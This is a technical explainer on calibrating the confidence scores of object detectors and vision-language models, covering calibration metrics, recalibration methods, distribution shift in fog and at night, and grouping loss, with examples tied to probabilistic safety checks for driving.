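The constant score does as well as any other on ECE, but it is useless for finding pedestrians and has by far the worst Brier score and log loss. Replacing the overconfident scores cuts the log loss by almost a quarter but hardly changes the Brier score, because squaring makes small gaps even smaller. A single wrong output with a score of exactly 0 or 1 makes the log loss infinite, which would happen at the first error with the cut-offs in the first video-search system.

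A Brier score of 0 requires more than perfect calibration, although *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* equates the two. Only a detector that gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one can reach 0, while the constant score above is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. For use in a model checker, the ECE and a reliability diagram check calibration more directly, and the Brier score or log loss can then catch scores that are calibrated but don't distinguish true statements from false ones.

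### Overconfident networks, and some exceptions

Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger made the problem widely known in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They compared a small image classifier from the 1990s with a much deeper one from the 2010s. The old network's average score was close to its accuracy. The new network was more accurate, but its average score was far higher than its accuracy.

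*Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (Roitberg, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in networks that classify what a car's driver is doing, such as talking on the phone. One network scored most of its predictions above 0.9, but its accuracy was much lower.

This pattern did not hold for all later classifiers. Minderer and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that some of the newest and most accurate image classifiers, especially those built without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. An engineer therefore can't infer a network's calibration from its age, size or accuracy. The same is true of detectors. In *Beyond Classification* (2023), RetinaNet and FCOS were equally accurate on medium-sized objects, but FCOS was better calibrated on them.

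### When is a box correct?

A classifier gives one answer per image, and the answer is right or wrong. A detector returns any number of boxes, none of them placed perfectly, and sometimes returns no box for an object that is there. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, defined calibration for this case as

$$P(\text{match} \mid \text{score} = p,\ \text{class} = y,\ \text{box} = r) = p.$$

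A match requires the right class and enough overlap, as before. Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The frequency in this definition is the detector's precision, the fraction of its boxes that match. Accuracy can't be used because it also counts the places the detector rightly left empty, and a list of boxes doesn't include those. Recall, the fraction of real objects found, can't be used either, because a missed object has no score to calibrate.

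Detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is expected calibration error computed over a detector's predicted boxes. Küppers and colleagues measured it for several pretrained detectors on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. For the same Faster R-CNN boxes and scores, D-ECE was 0.19 when a match required an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.6 and 0.32 when it required 0.75. A detector's observed frequency of correct detections therefore depends partly on the overlap threshold chosen to define a match.

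This convention penalizes errors on small objects especially heavily. If a box 6 pixels wide and high is off by 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically, its IoU is 0.29 and it counts as wrong. The same error on a box 60 pixels wide and high gives an IoU of 0.88. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which deals with tiny people in infrared drone images, therefore replaces IoU in the training target with a measure of closeness that does not depend on size.

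Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, proposed a localisation-aware ECE (LaECE), which compares the score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the matching boxes. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, compared the score with the IoU itself. They give the example of a car whose box has an IoU of 0.48. The ideal score for this box is 0 under D-ECE with a threshold of 0.5, and 0.48 under their own measure. But for the proposition "there is a car ahead", the right value is 1, because the car is there. Their measure suits someone who needs well-placed boxes, but a score that equals the expected overlap is not the probability of a proposition.

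None of these measures counts missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues evaluated Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors available at the time. At its chosen threshold, 89.9% of its boxes were correct, but it found 77.3% of the objects, so nearly a quarter of the objects had no box whose score could be recalibrated.

### Raw scores on familiar driving data

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K and tested them on another 3,563 clear images from the same dataset. A match required an IoU above 0.5.

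| Detector | ECE |
|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 |
| DETR | 0.438 |

Taken at face value, the ECEs suggest that the three YOLO detectors hardly need recalibration and that DETR's scores are useless as probabilities. However, the YOLO detectors' ECEs can hide large errors, depending on the score below which a test discards boxes. If a test keeps 10,000 boxes, and 9,500 of them score near zero and are wrong, the ECE is still only about 0.01 when the scores of the other 500, which include the boxes a car's controller would act on, are each off by 0.2.

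The cut-off can even change which detector ranks as best calibrated. Of five detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues compared, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE when they kept boxes scoring above 0.3 and the best when they kept boxes scoring above 0.7. An engineer should therefore measure calibration at the threshold the system will use.

DETR's poor result may be due more to its training than its design. It was also by far the least accurate of the five detectors, although all had the same 100 passes over the training data. Kuzucu and colleagues retrained a related detector, Deformable DETR, on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, using larger images and training four times as long as in earlier work. Its D-ECE was 0.029, compared with 0.138 in the earlier work.

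The error also depends on where in the software the score is read. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN's scores for object classes were too low before post-processing, the stage that removes surplus boxes, and too high afterwards.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration fits a function from raw scores to observed frequencies without changing the network. The function must be fitted on labelled data from outside the training set. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) warns that a detector calibrated on its own training images should not be considered well calibrated, because it performs differently on new images.

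Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced, divides every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax or sigmoid function. The chosen $T$ is the one that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out data. Scores move towards the middle if $T$ is above 1 and towards the extremes if it is below 1. In the invented table of 1,000 boxes, $T = 2.3$ turns a score of 0.96 into 0.80 and a score of 0.85 into 0.68. If every box has its bin's average score, the ECE falls from 0.129 to 0.015. Accuracy doesn't change, as with the doubled and halved logits earlier.

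Roitberg and colleagues trained a second network to choose $T$ for each video clip. This reduced the ECE on their driver-activity data to about 0.05, lower than with a single temperature, though the mismatch remained high for rare activities.

For a yes-or-no score, temperature scaling has a blind spot at 0.5. That score has a logit of zero, and zero divided by any $T$ is still zero. If 60% of the boxes with a score of 0.3 are correct, no temperature can lift them past 0.5. Platt scaling adds a shift,

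$$q' = \sigma(az + b),$$

where $z$ is the logit, and fits $a$ and $b$ in the same way. With $a = 1$ and $b = 1.25$, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.6. The curve that Yang and colleagues fitted for video search is a close relative, with the score itself in place of the logit.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the frequency of correct boxes never falls as the score rises. The procedure sorts the labelled boxes by score and starts with one group per box, whose value is 1 if the box is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Wherever a group has a higher value than the next one up, the procedure merges the two and gives them the average of their boxes. For example, suppose five boxes have scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second, fourth and fifth are correct. The starting values are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second value is higher than the third, so the procedure merges those groups, which gives 0,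 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Isotonic regression can fit almost any rising curve, but it needs plenty of data. In this example, it assigns a probability of 1 based on only two boxes.

Kuzucu and colleagues compared the three methods on Deformable DETR. The figures are the average gap between score and IoU, their own measure, on test images from the same source as the fitting data.

| Recalibration | COCO | Cityscapes |
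|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| Temperature scaling, usual form | 0.125 | 0.209 |
| Temperature scaling, tuned for detection | 0.106 | 0.127 |
| Platt scaling | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.077 | 0.090 |

Standard temperature scaling barely reduced calibration error. Most of its later improvement on Cityscapes came from fitting each class separately and excluding low-scoring boxes, which would otherwise dominate the fit. The shift term in Platt scaling reduced the error further. Across 14 detectors on COCO, isotonic regression reduced the error from 0.106–0.344 to 0.067–0.089, with almost no change in accuracy.

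Recalibration removes nearly all of the error measured by D-ECE, which is closer to a probability. Platt scaling reduced Deformable DETR's D-ECE from 0.128 to 0.009, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.013. Cal-DETR, the best method that changes the training, reached only 0.087. But the same Platt scaling raised the detector's LaECE from 0.132 to 0.163, so a function fitted for one event can make the score worse for another. The source of the fitting data also matters. Isotonic regression fitted on a different collection of photographs left the D-ECE at 0.142, worse than no recalibration.

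A single recalibration curve also cannot correct errors that cancel out within a bin. Küppers and colleagues recalibrated the detector SSD by replacing each score with the observed precision in its bin, which lowered the D-ECE to 0.013. When they also binned the boxes by width and height, the D-ECE was 0.107, hardly better than the raw detector's 0.114. Recalibrating by box size as well lowered this to 0.047, and part of the remaining error is probably due to chance, because there were many more bins. For another detector, R-FCN, the error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the pavement would first appear.

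### The probability that a road is empty

"No pedestrian is in the lane" is as common a proposition as its opposite, but a detector has no output for it. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested how well scores could stand in for the probability that a region of the image is empty. The scores were calibrated when read as probabilities for single pixels. But a region is empty only if all its pixels are, and multiplying many probabilities slightly below 1 gives a small result. For example, a thousand pixels that are each empty with probability 0.999 give 0.37. This calculation assumes that the pixels are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

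For regions of 1,000 pixels, the ECE of Faster R-CNN and CenterNet was 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.54 and Platt scaling to 0.002. The Platt scaling result held only for the region size used in the fit. On other sizes, the ECE returned to roughly its uncalibrated level. A car's lane covers a different number of pixels in every scene, so the recalibration would have to account for region size.

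### Detectors that accept words

The video-search systems use open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever a text describes. Many of these detectors build on CLIP or similar training, so their scores start out as similarities between image and text. A similarity of 0.7 does not imply that the detector is correct 70% of the time.

Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, tested three open-vocabulary detectors on COCO. Grounding DINO gave small objects an average score of 0.18 and large ones 0.52. For YOLO-World, the averages were 0.15 and 0.62. Some difference would be reasonable, since small objects are harder to locate, but the scores were too low for objects of every size. Over 56,630 boxes, the average gap was 0.38 for small objects and 0.21 for large ones. In one example, correctly placed boxes scored 0.08, 0.09 and 0.11.

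The ECE for the same boxes was 0.10 for small objects and 0.11 for large ones. An ECE can't be smaller than the average gap when both weight the boxes equally, so the larger gaps must be averaged differently, presumably with equal weight for each bin. Both measures indicate that the detector is underconfident, but by ECE its scores are no worse calibrated for small objects than for large ones.

Underconfidence can be as harmful as overconfidence when a requirement depends on an object being absent. If the requirement is that a car's path is always clear, low scores for real pedestrians make the computed probability of meeting it too high. The first video-search system used Grounded-SAM, which takes its boxes from Grounding DINO, and set the probability to zero for scores of 0.38 or below. In Soon and Hsieh's test, even a cut-off of 0.19 lost 70% of the small objects.

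They also proposed a correction that needs no labels, which raises each score to the power $1/T$. With $T = 1.28$ for small objects, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.17. The correction reduced the ECE for small objects from 0.102 to 0.047. In a separate test on images with both small and large objects, it lowered average precision, a summary of precision at all levels of recall, from 0.500 to 0.476 because more false boxes moved up the ranking. Where labels are available, isotonic regression is safer. In the comparison by Kuzucu and colleagues, it reduced Grounding DINO's average gap between score and IoU from 0.138 to 0.077.

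The wording of the text also causes errors in the scores. Soon and Hsieh kept the image and the box fixed and made the text more general, for instance changing "a dog" to "a pet", then "an animal", then "an object". Over eight kinds of object, the average score fell from 0.40 to 0.19. Every dog is an object, so the probability of "an object" can't be lower than that of "a dog". Scores that break this rule cannot all be probabilities of the statements in the text, whatever the test data. An automaton that used such scores for both propositions would give positive probability to a state with a dog and no object.

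*Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of such detectors on farm images, reports that the same object may score 0.78 with one prompt and 0.15 with another. The best threshold was 0.41 for SAM3, 0.30 for Grounding DINO, 0.24 for YOLO World and 0.10 for OWLv2, so a score of 0.35 would be too low to count as a detection with SAM3 but well above the threshold for OWLv2. The study also cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues, in which existing recalibration methods failed for classes that CLIP-based models had not seen. This is a problem for video search, where each user invents new propositions.

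*Grasp-HGN* (2025) reports overconfidence in a CLIP-based model that chooses grasps for a robot hand, so CLIP does not always lead to low scores. Sharan and colleagues found the same problem in Llama 3.2's answers. Finding out whether a particular model's scores are too high or too low requires testing that model with the prompts it will receive.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Recalibration helps if a network has learned roughly the right concepts and only its confidence scores are off. A neurosymbolic network trained only on final answers may have learned the wrong concepts, as did the one that swaps 3 and 4 and still gets every sum of 7 right. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, studied how confident such networks are.

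A reasoning shortcut is a set of wrong concepts that leads to the right answers. In one example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If a network reports a red light for every pedestrian, the car still stops whenever it should, so the network's training loss is as low as that of a correct network. The mistake becomes dangerous in a program whose rules let the car ignore red lights in an emergency, because the car may then drive at pedestrians.

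In a controlled test, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on sums of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, choosing the pairs so that only the digit 0 had an unambiguous meaning. The network got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. Its ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.02 for the sums and 0.69 for the digits. Two other neurosymbolic methods gave almost the same figures. Checking calibration only on the sums would therefore have missed the large error in the digit scores.

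The result was similar on BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images labelled with the actions that are safe. DeepProbLog reached an F1 score of 0.72 for the actions and 0.34 for concepts such as pedestrians and red lights. The ECE for the concepts was 0.84.

The proposed method, BEARS, trains several networks one after another, usually five to ten. Each network's training objective rewards correct final answers, concept scores that differ from the average of the networks trained so far, and less certain scores. The system then averages the concept scores of all the networks. If one network labels every pedestrian a red light and another labels every red light a pedestrian, the average is 0.5 for each. A concept that all the networks score highly keeps its high score.

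This lowered the ECE for digits from 0.69 to 0.37, while the best standard method tested with DeepProbLog reached 0.64. On the driving images, the ECE fell from 0.84 to 0.58 for all concepts together, and from 0.75 to 0.14 for the concepts that determine whether to drive on or stop. However, training took longer, and the ECE for the sums rose from 0.02 to 0.09.

An error of 0.37 is still far too large for a model checker. An average of 0.5 also isn't an estimate of a frequency, since it is wrong for both concepts if nine out of ten stops in the data are for red lights. A user can still take that average as a sign that the final answers could not settle which concept is which. In a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues used this sign to choose which objects a person should label. After 50 labels, concept accuracy exceeded 90%, whereas it levelled off at about 75% when they chose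 objects at random or by the network's ordinary scores.

Labelling the concepts themselves is the reliable fix, but it is expensive. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) favours taking concepts from large networks already trained on broad data. Such a network has learned the word "pedestrian" from sources other than the stopping rule, so this kind of swap is less likely. Its scores can still depend on the size of the object and the wording of the prompt.

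## Does calibration survive a change of conditions?

Most of the tests so far used images similar to those used for recalibration. But a car whose detector passes such a test on clear days will also drive at night, in fog and in other towns. Detectors often lose their calibration when conditions change like this, and a recalibrated network can even be worse calibrated than the original.

### Three changes and one recalibration map

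Fog makes some kinds of image more common and others rarer. This is a covariate shift if any given image is still as likely to show a pedestrian as before. Driving from a city centre to an industrial estate changes how common pedestrians are, which is a prevalence shift. A concept shift is a change in what a label means. For example, the people who labelled the test images may have counted scooter riders as pedestrians, whereas the safety requirement covers only people on foot.

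Suppose an engineer checks 1,000 boxes that a network scored at about 0.9 on clear days in the city, and 900 are correct. The recalibration function, or map, therefore leaves 0.9 unchanged. The table shows how each change might affect the boxes that the same network gives this score.

| Conditions | Correct boxes | Wrong boxes | Fraction correct | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, city centre | 900 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
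| Fog | 330 | 270 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Industrial estate | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Only people on foot count | 750 | 250 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

In fog, many real pedestrians no longer score 0.9, while some blurred posts and signs now do. The industrial estate has as many misleading posts as the city centre but only a ninth of the pedestrians. In the last row, the images are the same, but 150 boxes that used to count as correct no longer do because they show scooter riders. The recalibrated score is 0.90 in every row because the map's only input is the raw score.

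The fog result is consistent with covariate shift, in which each image keeps its probability of showing a pedestrian, because a score groups many different images together. Suppose that on clear days seven in eight of the boxes scored 0.9 come from sharp images, where 95% are correct, and the rest come from hazy images, where 55% are correct. Overall, 90% are correct. In fog, all the images are hazy, so only 55% are correct. Calibration would survive covariate shift if each score were the true probability for its own image, but recalibration only matches scores to the average accuracy across images.

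Conditions often change in several ways at once. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) includes tests on a set of chest X-rays in which the scanner, the patients and the frequency of disease all changed together. The curve that Yang and colleagues fitted on ImageNet and used on driving video was subject to all three kinds of change. Simple arithmetic can correct a score for a known change in prevalence, but the correction doesn't help if the images or the meaning of the labels changed too.

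### The braking car in fog

Suppose p in the braking chain is the recalibrated score of 0.90, leaving aside whether a fraction of correct boxes is the right kind of number for p. PRISM computes a probability of 0.99 for "always no collision". In fog, the detector gives a pedestrian the same score, so the model file is identical and PRISM returns 0.99 again. Using the observed frequency of 0.55 as p gives 1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.80, which makes a collision about 20 times as likely as PRISM's result implies.

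PRISM gives no warning, because the probabilities leaving each state still sum to one.

The detector may well give the pedestrian a lower score in fog, for example 0.80. The computed probability then falls to 0.96, which seems to account for the fog, but the right result is 0.70 if only 45% of the boxes with this score are correct in fog. An interval based on clear days doesn't help either. The interval of 0.7 to 0.95 from the first version of this example gave a worst case of 0.91, which is far too high for fog because 0.55 and 0.45 both lie below the interval.

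### From corrupted photographs to newer networks

In the best-known early test, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on increasingly corrupted ones. They used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each, giving 80 corrupted versions of a test set. They fitted temperature scaling on clean images only.

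They also tested two methods that average several predictions. The ensemble averages the outputs of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points. Dropout runs a single network many times, switching off random parts each time, and averages the results. The table gives the ECE on ImageNet. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the 80 corrupted versions exceeded.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
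|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose considerably as the corruption got stronger. Ensembles stayed the best calibrated. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the upper quartile of their ECE was 0.110, compared with 0.288 for raw scores.

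Temperature scaling made calibration worse on a different task, predicting whether people click on online adverts. Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the input categories with random ones, and the median ECE was 0.097 for raw scores and 0.113 after temperature scaling. The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, so averaging didn't improve calibration here, although it did improve the Brier score.

An input can also belong to none of a network's classes, like a deer in front of a detector trained on cars and people. With most of the methods, networks trained on handwritten digits made high-confidence predictions on images from a dataset without digits.

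Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that very high confidence far from the training data is unavoidable for a large class of networks. A ReLU unit passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The proof takes an input $x$ and multiplies it by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some value of $\alpha$, no unit switches any more, and the logits are

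$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha Vx + a,$$

where $V$ is a fixed matrix and $a$ a fixed vector. The gap between the largest logit and the others then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the softmax score of the top class approaches 1. This holds for almost every $x$, provided that no two classes have identical rows in $V$, which is hardly a restriction for a normally trained network.

For example, suppose the logit gap between two classes is $0.5\alpha + 0.5$. The top score is 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.996 at $\alpha = 10$. A temperature of 2 lowers the score at $\alpha = 10$ to 0.94, but the score at $\alpha = 20$ is still 0.995. No fixed temperature can prevent this, because a large enough $\alpha$ still brings the score close to 1.

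The theorem doesn't directly apply to camera images, because their pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues point this out, but they could still use the idea to construct images with high scores. To address the problem, they trained networks to give low scores to noise images. This also lowered the scores for unrelated photographs, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar. A low score for a strange image is safer than a high one, but it is still not an estimate of how often the answer is right.

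Not all networks become overconfident when conditions change. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older image classifiers with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. The newer networks were underconfident on clean ImageNet photographs. Heavier corruption lowered these networks' accuracy more than their confidence scores, which narrowed the gap between the two and reduced the ECE.

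Recalibration can undo this lucky effect. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.80 to answers that are right 90% of the time on clean images, and recalibration raises the score to 0.90. If only 80% of those answers are right on corrupted images, the raw score would be correct there and the recalibrated one 0.10 too high. In the tests by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE on the most heavily corrupted images by 0.034.

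The newer networks lost this advantage on medical images. After Hekler and colleagues retrained them on photographs of skin lesions, the ECE rose with the number of errors, as in older networks. Hekler and colleagues attribute the advantage on ImageNet to earlier training on huge numbers of similar photographs. An engineer who fine-tunes a modern network on a small driving dataset therefore can't assume that its scores will stay calibrated in fog.

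### Detectors at night

Mahin and colleagues also tested their five detectors, which had trained only on clear days, on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another driving dataset, ACDC. For Faster R-CNN, the ECE was highest in rain, at 0.284. The table compares clear days with night, the condition in which all five detectors lost the most accuracy.

| Detector | ECE, clear | ECE, night | Pedestrians found, clear | Pedestrians found, night |
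|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 45% | 25% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.014 | 54% | 32% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 55% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 59% | 39% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 55% | 31% |

Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO detectors' confidence remains reliable in bad weather, and the ECE over all boxes supports this. YOLOv8m's precision on pedestrians even rose slightly at night, from 0.74 to 0.78, but it found far fewer of them, and the ECE doesn't count missed pedestrians. If p in the braking chain is the fraction of pedestrians found, the chance of a collision would rise from 0.21 to 0.47, although the ECE improved. The fractions of pedestrians found include small, distant ones, so a real car would probably do better in both cases.

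Pooling the classes also hides errors on rare ones. YOLOv8m's precision for trucks fell from 0.65 on clear days to 0.13 at night, though the night figure is rough because the night images contain only 22 trucks. They contain 2,000 cars, so errors on trucks hardly affect the overall ECE. A video automaton with a proposition for trucks would still use the detector's confidence scores for trucks.

The clear and night images come from different datasets, so darkness may not explain the whole difference. Cameras, streets and labelling habits can differ too. The test is realistic, because a new place usually brings several changes at once, but it can't separate their effects.

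*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a 2026 survey of detectors in new domains, says that confidence scores can become too high or too low and that the error can differ by class, object size and region. It also warns that calibration can get worse even when training has made a network's internal features look alike in the old and new domains. Better accuracy after such training therefore doesn't prove that the scores are better calibrated.

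### Vision-language models and new questions

A vision-language model's calibration can change with the kind of question it is asked. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions from each of two datasets. On VQAv2, the average confidence score was 0.999, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. On COCO, every score was again above 0.9, and 91.1% of the answers were right.

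A map fitted on COCO would turn these scores into about 0.91, which would be about 0.35 too high on VQAv2. If the score hardly varies, no map based on it alone could separate right answers from wrong ones. The very high scores may partly come from the way token probabilities were combined over short answers, according to the paper. Scores from a small model, SmolVLM2-500M, were too low on COCO. They were mostly between 0.37 and 0.63, although 92.2% of the model's answers were right.

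Another approach trains the model to state its confidence as a number. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains models to give one number for visual perception and another for reasoning, and reports better calibration that carries over to unfamiliar benchmarks. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) casts doubt on what these numbers measure. It varied parts of a model's written reasoning and found that the visual confidence hardly changed in 64–73% of cases before this training and in 70–79% after it. If the number doesn't depend on the model's own description of the image, good calibration on benchmarks may come more from the typical difficulty of the questions, which can change with a new task.

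### Remedies and what each assumes

**Ensembles** rely on networks giving different scores to unfamiliar images. If five networks score a dark shape at 0.98, 0.90, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.22, the average is 0.61, a reasonable sign of doubt. But if all five were trained on the same daytime images, they may all score a pedestrian at night near zero, and the average will be near zero too. Larger ensembles also need more computation, though Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit from five networks.

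Of all the remedies, ensembles have the strongest evidence. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks with realistic changes, including new hospitals, scanners and places. Under these changes, ensembles of three were better calibrated than single networks, whichever recalibration method was used. The best results came from networks that started from large pretrained models such as CLIP, with temperature scaling applied to each network before averaging. Recalibrating after averaging gave better scores on familiar images but worse ones on new images. These tests covered classifiers, so they don't show how well ensembles would fix a detector's missed objects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, found that ensembles helped only partly under heavy cloud. In the same conditions, temperature scaling fitted on clean images changed one model's ECE from 0.400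 to 0.403.

**Importance weighting** uses unlabelled images from the new conditions to give each old labelled example a weight,

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

and then fits the recalibration map on the weighted examples. In the earlier example, one in eight of the boxes scored 0.9 came from hazy images. If half of them do in the new conditions, each hazy box gets a weight of 4 and each sharp one a weight of 0.57. The weighted fraction of correct boxes is 0.75, which is right for the new mixture.

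This is exact only if hazy boxes are still correct 55% of the time and the weights are right. Also, 800 boxes weighted this way are only about as informative as 350 unweighted ones. If the old data contain no night images, weighting cannot make up for their absence. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, found that existing methods for calibrating on unlabelled new data often fail in practice, particularly when the old and new data differ greatly.

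**Recalibration on perturbed data** fits the map from scores to probabilities on labelled images with added fog, blur or noise. The labels stay valid because adding fog to an image doesn't remove the pedestrian in it. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that this works only as far as the artificial changes resemble the real ones. A single map also averages over conditions. Suppose half the boxes scored 0.9 come from clear images, where 90% of them are correct, and half from foggy images, where 55% are. The map returns 0.725, which is too low for the clear images and too high for the foggy ones. An engineer could fit a separate map for each kind of weather, but would then need labels for each and a reliable way to tell which map applies.

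Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the recalibration data. Adding about one texture for every ten ordinary images improved single networks' calibration under all the changes they studied, even for medical images. But it often made calibration worse on familiar images, and in ensembles it often made calibration worse on new images too.

**Density-aware recalibration** changes the temperature for each output according to how unusual the network's internal features are. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, built such a method for detectors that place three-dimensional boxes around objects. They measured how closely the features behind a box resemble those of correctly detected objects in the training data, and set the temperature to

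$$T(z) = T\,\bigl(1 + \gamma \tanh(s\,d(z))\bigr),$$

where $d(z)$ measures how typical the features $z$ are, $s$ controls how strongly this matters and $\gamma$ limits the change. With $T = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, the temperature can rise to 2.25 for very unusual features. A raw score of 0.90 then becomes 0.73, compared with 0.81 at the usual temperature.

Beemelmanns and colleagues report that this method beat standard recalibration in familiar and changed conditions, for both a camera-based detector and one that uses lidar, which measures distances with lasers. The method assumes that unusual features mean more errors. This assumption fails when the meaning of a label changes, because the features stay the same. Roschewitz and colleagues found that an earlier density-aware method for classifiers improved calibration considerably on mammograms from different scanners, changed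 it little on many other datasets, and made it worse for some combinations on tissue slides.

**Adaptation with unlabelled data** uses new images to adjust the network or its scores. Many such methods treat the network's own high-scoring outputs as labels for further training. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* describes how this can train the network on its own mistakes. For example, if a post in fog scores 0.95 as a pedestrian, the network is trained to call it a pedestrian. These methods therefore rely on the scores being accurate in the new conditions, even though they are meant to correct inaccurate scores.

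Penso's method avoids this by estimating the network's accuracy in the new conditions from its accuracy on the old data and the difference between the two sets of images. It then adjusts the scores to match this estimate. The result depends on how well the difference between the images predicts the loss of accuracy. Even a correct estimate of overall accuracy doesn't determine how the errors are distributed between high and low scores, or between pedestrians and cars.

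### What only labels can show

No method can recalibrate a detector for new conditions from unlabelled images alone. Two foggy towns could produce camera images so similar that no statistical test could tell them apart. Suppose the detector scores 200 dark shapes at 0.9 in each town, but 180 of them are pedestrians in the first town and only 110 in the second, where the rest are posts. Any method that uses only the images and the network's outputs gives the same recalibrated score in both towns, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. The methods above avoid this only by making assumptions that rule out one of the two cases.

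Unlabelled images can still show that something has changed. If the average score for pedestrians falls from 0.8 to 0.6 overnight, an engineer has good reason to stop trusting the old calibration map. But stable scores don't show that the map still holds, because the fraction of correct boxes can drop while the scores stay the same, as in the example with scooter riders.

A small number of labels from the new conditions can reveal a large calibration error. If 55% of the boxes scored 0.9 are correct in fog, the fraction correct in a random sample of 50 such boxes will usually be within 0.14 of 0.55, which is enough to rule out 0.90. With 400 boxes, the margin is about 0.05. Finding missed pedestrians takes more work, because someone has to search whole frames, not just check the boxes. The labels also describe only the conditions they come from, so a sample from light fog in one town is weak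 evidence about thick fog in another.

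## If a score is calibrated, is it the probability that the property holds in this scene?

Suppose the labelled images cover every condition the car will meet, in the right proportions, and recalibration has made the detector's scores match the observed frequencies. Two thirds of the boxes that score 0.8 come from daytime images, where 95% of them are correct. The other third come from night images, where 50% are correct. The score is calibrated because the overall fraction of correct boxes is 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.80. But on a night drive, a score of 0.8 is 0.30 higher than the probability that the box is correct.

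The score is wrong at night because calibration concerns an average over the whole population of images, day and night together, while a car drives in one condition at a time. Distribution shift is not the cause, since night images had their proper share of the data.

### Grouping loss

Grouping loss measures how much the true frequency varies among cases with the same score. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, built an estimator for it and applied it to pretrained networks. Write $S$ for the score, $Y$ for the outcome (1 if the box is correct, 0 if it is wrong) and $Q$ for the true probability of a correct box given the whole image. $C$ is the average of $Q$ over all cases with the same score, which is the number that recalibration tries to estimate. The expected Brier score then splits into three parts:

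$$E[(S-Y)^2] = E[(S-C)^2] + E[(C-Q)^2] + E[(Q-Y)^2]$$

The first part is the calibration loss, and the second is the grouping loss. The third is the uncertainty that would remain even if the score equaled $Q$. If every daytime box in the example has $Q = 0.95$ and every night box has $Q = 0.50$, the three parts are 0, 0.045 and 0.115. The square root of the grouping loss, 0.21, is the typical distance between the score and $Q$.

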